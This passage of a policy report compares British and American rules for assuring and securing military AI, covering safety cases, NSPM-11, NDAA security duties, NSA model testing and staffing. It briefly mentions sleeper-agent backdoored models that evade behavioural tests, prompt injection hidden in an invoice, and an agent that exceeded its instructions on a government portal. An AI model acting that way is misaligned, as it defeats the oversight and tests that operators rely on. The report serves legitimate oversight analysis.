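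British approval covers each use of AI, while an American authorisation covers a host system for a stated use. The difference is small in practice, because both countries should reassess the ship detector if somebody connects it to a missile, but it matters more for human control. MOD requires teams to state, for every agreed use, where people exercise control and who is accountable. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's main pathway for buying software has no fixed check, before a programme enters its execution phase, that human oversight is technically possible.

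After a model is updated, the MOD requires tests of both its old and new behaviour. It also requires a new risk assessment if a material change in scope or output could alter the overall risk. The American rule is similar. Neither country automatically requires new approval when a model's weights change, so someone has to notice that the risk has changed.

The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) recommends that early machine-learning models in British military aircraft stay fixed after training, and suggests monitoring them with conventional software. Fixing a model is sensible for an aircraft but less suitable for a ship detector, because an enemy can change its ships' camouflage every month.

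Frequent updates require a supplier who will keep testing. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says that MOD has not yet turned its monitoring and reassurance duties into concrete contract terms. Better tools could reduce the work. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-based defence systems, points to a program that produces a dated assurance record after each patch, so an official can see what changed and why.

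### Do safety cases become paperwork?

The loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 is a British precedent for this objection. The surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The MOD and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, so they treated the work as a formality.

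AI could make assurance cases harder to judge. If a team can generate a fluent case in an afternoon, good writing no longer shows that anyone has thought about the risks. Length adds to the difficulty. The two industrial safety cases used in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* have 317 and 506 elements, more than a busy official is likely to check. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) reports using software to write 70 cases for an EU cybersecurity law. It describes linking each claim to specific local evidence as a significant challenge, which the system tries to meet.

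Without objective criteria for accepting an assurance case, two competent auditors could also reach different verdicts on it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports discussions in which participants said such criteria were hard to find.

The best reply is that a safety case gives critics specific claims to challenge. A reader who knows how engineers divide satellite images could find the flaw in the navy's first claim within minutes, whereas a box ticked "tested" would hide it. This works only if somebody outside the project has the time and authority to look for flaws. Software can help with the search. The defeaters study started with 171 AI-generated objections to the two industrial cases, though people still have to decide which of those objections matter.

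The British Army, which has to apply the directive, told MOD that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". For urgent projects, *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide on the same military ethics website, suggests starting from similar work in a library of earlier uses. That would save a lot of writing, but a team reusing the navy's case in the Arctic would still need new test images, because the old ones would not show sea ice.

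## NSPM-11 and the NSA: the current American rules and the staff who apply them

NSM-25, a memorandum that President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, gave American national security agencies something like the British directive, with a common list of AI uses to avoid, uses that needed extra care, and steps to take before starting. President Trump withdrew it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with NSPM-11. The new memorandum sets goals and deadlines, but leaves most of the steps to documents that were due in September and October.

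### The 2024 framework

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed nine kinds of risk from agencies' own use of AI, including poor performance, spillage and manipulation by enemies. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the steps for managing them.

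The framework banned nine uses, some outright and others unless the agency met certain conditions. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, and they could not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only if it had been rigorously tested and was overseen by trained staff who were responsible for the estimates. An intelligence report based solely on AI output had to carry a warning to the reader.

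A second group, "high-impact" uses, needed extra safeguards. Suppose an agency wanted a model that reads staff computer logs and flags possible insider threats. Because a flag could cost somebody a job, the framework presumed that this use was high-impact. Before switching the model on, the agency had to:

- write down its purpose, expected benefits and likely failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives
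- check the quality of the data, or get a description from the supplier if it couldn't see the data
- test the model in realistic conditions
- have somebody outside the development team evaluate it for this use, as far as practicable
- train the operators in its limits and guard against their relying on it too much
- decide who would answer for decisions based on its output

If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the model. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a step for up to a year at a time, but had to give written reasons and tell the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers every year. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth created in January 2026, has no comparable published duty.

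The framework had gaps. It left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive, and phrases such as "to the extent practicable" gave agencies in a hurry some leeway. Agencies had 180 days to comply, so the safeguards became compulsory only in April 2025. Trump withdrew them a little over 13 months later, which was hardly long enough to learn whether they worked.

### A parts-ordering agent and four tests

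The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars. Adoption means finding uses for AI and giving staff the most advanced models "without delay". Adaptation means adjusting commercial and open-source models, and building custom ones where security or the mission requires it. Assurance requires agencies to test their systems and make sure that suppliers cannot disable them. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use, and rules out censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

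The assurance pillar requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The table gives a slightly shortened definition of each term, and a test of it for an imaginary agent that orders spare parts for an air base.

| Property | Definition | A test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Give the agent 1,000 ordinary past orders and count how many it fills correctly |
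| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | Repeat the test with incomplete forms, unfamiliar part numbers and a failing network |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Change the goal from lowest price to fastest delivery, and check that its choices follow while spending limits still hold |
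| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct them | Start a run of wrong orders and time how long staff take to notice, stop and reverse it |

An agent could pass one test and fail the next. One that fills 970 of the 1,000 ordinary orders correctly, but only 640 when the forms are incomplete, may be reliable enough for routine work but isn't robust. Controllability depends on the staff as much as on the model. If the agent places 30 wrong orders a minute and staff need four minutes to notice and stop it, they have 120 orders to cancel.

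Steerability is the hardest of the four to establish because its definition refers to internal behaviour, and a tester normally sees only what the agent does. The sleeper-agent models in earlier research behaved as instructed until their trigger appeared, so they would probably have passed a test like the one in the table.

Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, calls this standard "precise" in his commentary with Horowitz. The definitions make clear what to measure, but NSPM-11 sets no pass marks. It therefore doesn't settle whether 970 correct orders out of 1,000 is good enough, or whether the answer changes when the part is for an ambulance. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and most of those means were still to come when he wrote.

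In NSPM-11, "AI incident response" covers malfunctions, attacks, and any loss or spillage of data, intentional or not. This definition should help security staff immediately, because they don't have to find a culprit before they start responding.

### How much did NSPM-11 change?

EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, thinks the change was large and harmful. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights but gives agencies little guidance on protecting them, whereas the 2024 framework set out concrete steps. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also describes a decisive shift, from prioritising cautious governance to prioritising fast adoption. The administration presents caution and speed as compatible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs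 Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises both advanced, secure systems and responsible use.

Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon under Biden, sees "more continuity than change". He has a good case on the goals. NSM-25 also warned that the United States could lose ground to rivals if it moved too slowly, and told agencies to speed up the approval of AI for national security systems. Both presidents kept responsibility for military AI within a human chain of command. Some of the orders are almost the same. Biden gave the NSA director 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in these systems, and Trump gave the NSA and others 120 days to produce a strategy with baseline security practices.

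EPIC is right about procedures. The framework required the agency with the insider-threat model to take specific steps, and an inspector could have asked for the paperwork from each. NSPM-11 requires the model to be lawful, tested and reliable, but it contains no presumption that this use is riskier than sorting travel forms, and it doesn't require an evaluator from outside the development team. It also doesn't repeat the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions. Other policies cover nuclear weapons, so the omission doesn't permit removing humans, but the rule is no longer in the document where AI staff would look for it.

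EPIC's other complaint is that NSPM-11 refers several times to the privacy and civil liberties of American "citizens", although the law also protects many non-citizens in the United States. EPIC points out that a memorandum can't take those rights away. However, a programme manager who reads only the memorandum might design safeguards for citizens and forget everybody else.

Some of the lost steps may return. NSPM-11 orders a new governance policy that should match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate. Those rules, a 2025 memorandum known as M-25-21, still have a high-impact category, with testing and an impact assessment before use. If the new policy copies them, Horowitz will look right about procedures too. But Trump withdrew the old framework at once and gave officials 90 days to write a replacement, so agencies had at least a summer without either. (The Pentagon's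 ordinary approval procedure continued, and a model still needed a host system with an authority to operate.)

### What was due in September and October

NSPM-11's 90-day deadline fell on 3 September 2026 and its 120-day deadline on 3 October. These are the products that matter most for security staff:

| Due | Product | Responsible | What the deadline requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Office of Management and Budget | Issue it |
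| 3 September | Updated directive on autonomy in weapons | Secretary of War | Issue it |
| 3 September | Computing roadmap, which should include an AI test range | White House science and budget offices | Develop the roadmap |
| 3 October | Joint strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War, NSA director | Develop it and submit it for review |
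| 3 October | Standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation | NSA director, Director of National Intelligence | Submit them for review |
| 3 October | AI curriculum for national security staff | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War | Develop and implement it |

By early December 2026 none of these seems to have appeared in public. This is only weak evidence that officials missed their deadlines. They could meet the deadline for test methods by sending a classified document to two people in the White House, and they had to publish it only "where appropriate". The September deadline for the test range covered only a plan, and under the memorandum the range itself depends on money from Congress. A classified annex, also due in September, would not be public even if officials had finished it on time.

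The silence about the curriculum is more surprising, because the memorandum calls for implementation as well as a plan, and a course for staff across the defence and intelligence agencies would be hard to keep secret. The missing governance policy probably does the most practical harm, because agencies are supposed to revise their own rules once it is published. Until then, an authorising official who wants to know whether the insider-threat model needs an independent evaluation has no new national rule to consult.

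Part of the explanation may be that the same committee had too much to do. A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the Committee on National Security Systems and gave it 30 days to revise its own procedures, 60 to issue a roadmap, and 90 to review all its existing policies. The AI policy was due in the middle of that review.

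New rules for reporting incidents arrive in stages. The NSA director had 60 days to recommend standards, the committee has another 60 to adopt them, and agencies then get 60 more to change their own procedures. If each stage took the full 60 days, agencies would finish around 9 December 2026. Each agency must also keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems. The 2024 framework required a yearly inventory of high-impact AI uses, which was more helpful for finding risky models because one system can host many uses.

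### What Congress ordered

A president can't withdraw an act of Congress by memorandum, so some of the firmer duties come from the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. Besides the ban on DeepSeek, it has three sections on AI security:

- **Section 1512** gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI. The policy must deal with threats such as prompt injection, tampering with models and theft of them, and set standards for testing and monitoring.
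- **Section 1513** concerns suppliers. The Pentagon must develop a framework of physical and cyber security requirements for companies that provide it with AI, covering risks such as insiders, poisoned data and stolen weights.
- **Section 1515** adds the particular security problems of AI to the annual cybersecurity training that service members and civilian staff take.

Section 1512 also required the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees by 31 August 2026. It is unclear whether the report was late, because such reports are often not published. Publishing even a short unclassified version would let suppliers and outside researchers see which of the listed threats the policy deals with properly.

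Section 1513 is meant to build on existing schemes, especially the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which contractors show that they protect the Pentagon's sensitive but unclassified information. In the scheme's first phase, which began in November 2025, companies mostly assess themselves. The second phase would have required many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor from November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it in July 2026.

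Contractors still have to protect the information, and a company that lies about its security can face heavy penalties. But the suspension removed the most obvious way to check AI suppliers under section 1513. Suppose a small company that labels images for a target detector reports that only six people can change the labels. An outside assessor would have looked at the user accounts. Without one, the agency has to send its own staff or accept the company's word. The certificate would have covered the company's network but not the behaviour of the finished detector.

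Congress may add to these duties. A Senate panel has approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But a panel's approval is an early step, and security staff can't rely on the rules until they become law.

### The NSA's centre, from AI to "super intelligence"

The NSA's AI security center, set up in September 2023, does much of the technical work. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, said it would work with industry, universities, the national laboratories and foreign partners, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The center covered AI in national security systems and in the companies that supply the military.

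The AI Security Center became best known for its guidance, such as the advice it published with American and allied agencies in April 2024 for organisations that deploy AI systems built by others. Under this advice, an agency should inspect an imported model in a separate, secure area before connecting it to its working network, and keep the weights in specially protected storage. The parts-ordering agent, for example, would spend a few weeks placing orders with imaginary suppliers before it placed a real one.

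On 22 May 2025 the NSA released the unit's joint guidance on the data used to train and operate AI. It covers data from untrustworthy sources, deliberate poisoning and drift, which is gradual change in the data a model receives. Drift can happen without an attacker. If the air base replaces its aircraft, for example, the agent's knowledge of which parts wear out first gradually becomes wrong. The guidance recommends digital signatures and records of origin to protect against tampering, but these don't help with drift, because the new data is genuine. To detect drift, staff have to compare recent data and results with older ones.

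The NSA still used the unit's original name in May 2026, when it published advice on connecting agents to tools. By November it was calling the unit the Super Intelligence Security Center. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, but the government now applies the term to AI in general, including modest models. Contractors searching for the centre's guidance have to try both names.

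The unit's definition of its subject changed less than its title. It describes practices to protect "training data, models, abilities, and lifecycles" from attacks, thefts and damage. The wording comes almost unchanged from NSM-25, the memorandum that Trump withdrew. The main difference is that the Biden White House included physical attacks, while the NSA's version mentions only digital ones. That excludes the physical theft of a disk, which would be a strange omission in practice for an agency that also advises on securing data centres.

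NSPM-11 gives the centre a larger role in protecting American AI companies. The centre must build partnerships with willing developers, which may involve sharing intelligence on threats, running joint red-team exercises, helping to vet staff, and defending against rivals who copy a model by training on its answers. The centre is also supplying expertise to a study by the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, of how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

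The centre gives advice and cannot approve or forbid an agency's AI system. The NSA director has stronger powers and can issue emergency directives. Under NSPM-12, the director also runs a technical centre that evaluates and certifies the security of national security systems, and the NSA may examine an agency's systems for weaknesses if it first tells that agency's chief information officer.

### Access to "all" the models

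The NSA also tests what new commercial models can do before their public release. Under NSM-25, a civilian institute in the Commerce Department, later renamed CAISI, was the main contact for developers and ran voluntary, unclassified tests. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The Energy Department did the same for nuclear risks.

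The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA a more central role. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber agency) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. According to Horizon, the NSA director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and companies can share models with the government before release under a voluntary framework. CAISI's parent, NIST, is only consulted on the benchmark and the framework.

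In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to every AI model, but did not say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the wider administration was also withholding information.

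The NSA is well placed to test models because its staff know how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and they can try a model on classified attack methods that a civilian laboratory may never see. Complete access would also keep testing from missing the most dangerous model, which could belong to a company that declines to share it.

Nguyen describes the new approach as bringing testing in-house. That suits a government that depends on these models, but OpenAI and others in the industry have argued for keeping evaluations in a civilian agency. Their position is understandable, because the NSA director also commands American offensive cyber operations and may have a reason to use a new kind of flaw found by a model rather than have it repaired. Foreign customers might also trust a model less if they knew that an intelligence agency had handled it before release. And keeping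 copies of every unreleased model in one place would attract foreign spy services.

Some of these objections depend on how the NSA gets access. It could test models through a connection to the developer's servers, so the weights never leave the company. It could also promise to report flaws in widely used software within a fixed time. CAISI could publish an unclassified summary of each test. None of these measures would harm the tests much, although work on classified methods would probably require a copy of the model on the NSA's own machines.

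### Dangerous to others, or safe to use?

The NSA's tests measure what somebody could do to others with a model, so a military customer would learn very little from a company's statement, even a true one, that the NSA had tested its model. The Biden White House explicitly separated such testing from judging whether an agency could use a model for national security. That judgement was outside the civilian institute's duties and belonged to the agency that wanted the model.

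| | What could it do to others? | Is it safe to use here? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find the most harm a skilled attacker could do with the model | Estimate how the model will behave in a particular job |
| Safeguards | Testers often remove them or get round them | Testers leave them as users will have them |
| Setting | Simulated targets | The agency's own data, tools and permissions |
| A success rate of 10 per cent | Alarming, because an attacker can try again | Useless, because the job fails nine times in ten |

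The arithmetic differs too. A test of dangerous abilities looks for the best result from any method the testers can think of:

ability = max over methods m of P(success | m)

For deployment, an agency needs a sum over the work the model will actually do:

expected harm per task = Σ P(task) × P(failure | task) × harm from the failure

Suppose 99 per cent of the parts agent's orders are routine, and it gets 1 per cent of those wrong at a cost of $100 each. The remaining 1 per cent are urgent orders for grounded aircraft, and it gets 5 per cent of those wrong at a cost of $50,000 each. The routine orders contribute about $1 to the expected harm per order and the urgent ones $25. A tester who drew 100 orders at random would probably see at most one urgent order, although urgent orders cause about 96 per cent of the expected harm. Testing several hundred urgent orders separately would be much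 better.

The two kinds of test can give opposite results. A model that can't attack anything may still obey an instruction hidden in an invoice, and one that is excellent at breaking into networks may be very good at ordering parts. Tests of attacking ability still matter, because an agent that exceeds its instructions, as OpenAI's did on the Australian portal, can get further if it is better at finding and exploiting flaws. An authorising official should therefore ask for those results and use them to judge how bad the worst case could be, and use the agency's own tests to judge how likely it is.

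### What four people need to know

People in different jobs need different knowledge of models, and most of them don't need to be able to build one.

| Role | What they need to know | A mistake they might otherwise make |
|---|---|---|
| Security officer | What the model can read, change and send, and which updates alter the risk | Treating a new connection to the mail system as a minor software change |
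| Tester | How to choose test data, and how uncertain a result from a small sample is | Reporting 95 per cent accuracy from 20 images as a firm result |
| Red-teamer | Ordinary intrusion, plus how to search for inputs that mislead a model | Trying each public attack once and reporting no weakness |
| Intelligence analyst | What a score means, what the model misses, and where each statement came from | Counting two AI summaries of the same report as two sources |

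An authorising official needs a little statistics to interpret a tester's report that a detector is 95 per cent accurate. If the detector was right on 19 of 20 images, its true accuracy could be as low as about 75 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it was right on 1,900 of 2,000, the range is roughly 94 to 96 per cent. An official who doesn't ask how many images were used can't tell these two results apart.

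The analyst's mistake is a form of circular reporting, in which one rumour reaches an agency by several routes and so seems to be confirmed. Intelligence agencies have long worried about this. A language model makes the mistake easier to make because it can turn one foreign newspaper story into three differently worded summaries. The analyst needs a link from each statement to the original document, and needs to open it routinely. Under the 2024 framework, readers of a report based solely on AI got a warning. NSPM-11 doesn't require one, so for now each agency's own rules determine whether readers are warned.

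### Job titles and training

The Pentagon lists its technical jobs in the DoD Cyber Workforce Framework, a catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills for each work role. When it added AI, it defined five roles: a specialist who designs and builds AI, a test and evaluation specialist, a risk and ethics specialist, an adoption specialist who helps users, and an innovation leader who sets direction. None of the five has "security" in its title. The Pentagon puts security managers and red-teamers under older cybersecurity roles, whose descriptions it wrote mainly for ordinary software.

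Staff in these roles must qualify under a Pentagon manual issued in 2023. They need a suitable degree, course or professional certificate, and must then show on the job that they can do the work. This is sensible for general skills, but a security manager could hold a valid certificate without ever having studied prompt injection.

Section 1515 requires some AI content in the annual cybersecurity course that everybody takes, which should at least discourage people from entering secrets into chatbots. The curriculum in NSPM-11 is for "relevant personnel" and should cover what current models can do, where they fail and what that means for security. The 2024 framework required more specific training for high-impact uses, in which operators had to learn the limits and expected failures of the particular product they were using. Knowing that detectors can fail in snow helps an analyst, but it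 is more useful to know that a particular detector misses half the tanks in snow, because the analyst can then act on that.

### Too few testers?

There is no good public count of how many AI security staff the agencies have or need. Horizon describes an urgent shortage. It has an interest in saying so because it runs fellowships to fill such jobs, but some of its details are hard to dismiss. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the June executive order, has only a few dozen people, and some of those who worked on AI had recently left. NSPM-11 tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers, which also suggests they don't have enough people.

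A rough calculation suggests why testers in particular are likely to be in short supply. The agency in the earlier example, with three models and 20 uses, needed 240 rounds of tests a year. If each round takes two people one week, that is 480 weeks of work, or nearly 11 full-time testers at 45 working weeks a year. Automation could reduce this considerably, but people would still have to write the automated tests and investigate the failures.

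The Pentagon has fewer people to check the testers' work. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and went beyond what the law required. He had a point, since the armed services run most of the tests themselves and the cut did not remove those testers. But the office is valuable because it is independent. It reviews the services' test plans and reports to Congress, and a programme manager cannot overrule it. With half the staff, it can review fewer plans, while AI systems that change every few months require more of them.

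### Separate specialists or better-trained staff?

An agency with a limited budget can hire AI security specialists or teach its existing staff more about AI. The argument for specialists is strongest where the work is difficult and rare. Searching a model's weights for a backdoor, or writing new attacks against a particular agent, takes skills that a security manager would use perhaps twice a year and forget in between. A central team of specialists can also maintain the collections of clean and poisoned models that TrojAI's detectors needed, and use what it learns in one office to help others.

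But specialists are expensive, and AI companies can usually pay them more. Specialists may also miss what matters to the users. In the Pentagon's medical exercise, the best testers were clinicians, who could see that a summary had left out an allergy. Chiulli found the worst problems in the Army's battlefield network without any special knowledge of AI, since anybody trained in security knows that a network needs access limits and logs. If every AI project has to wait for one of a few experts, the delays will strengthen the case of officials who want to drop the checks.

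Training existing staff takes less time per person than is sometimes assumed, but the total is large. A one-week course for 2,000 security officers takes 80,000 working hours, about as much as 44 people work in a year. An agency could instead use those hours to employ 44 full-time specialists for a year. If it approved 1,500 AI uses a year, the specialists could spend a little over a week on each, but nobody in the office would be watching when someone later connected the model to the mail system.

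Short courses may also leave people too trusting of AI, as Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggested. That is a reason to spend less of the week on how neural networks work and more on watching the agency's own model make mistakes.

On balance, money is better spent training existing staff for the everyday work of permissions, logs and updates, and keeping a small expert team for the models and uses where a mistake would do serious harm. Few agencies could keep such a team busy, so the NSA's centre and the national laboratories are the natural places for one. Each agency would still need one or two people who understand enough to know when to ask the experts for help.

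NSPM-11 also calls for a National Security Strategic Reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help when needed. The Office of Personnel Management had until 3 October to begin setting it up. The reserve could give agencies occasional access to people they could never hire full-time. Many members would presumably work for the companies whose models they might have to examine, so the office will need rules on conflicts of interest. It also needs to complete members' security clearances in advance, because an expert still waiting for one can't examine a classified network when an agent starts copying files.
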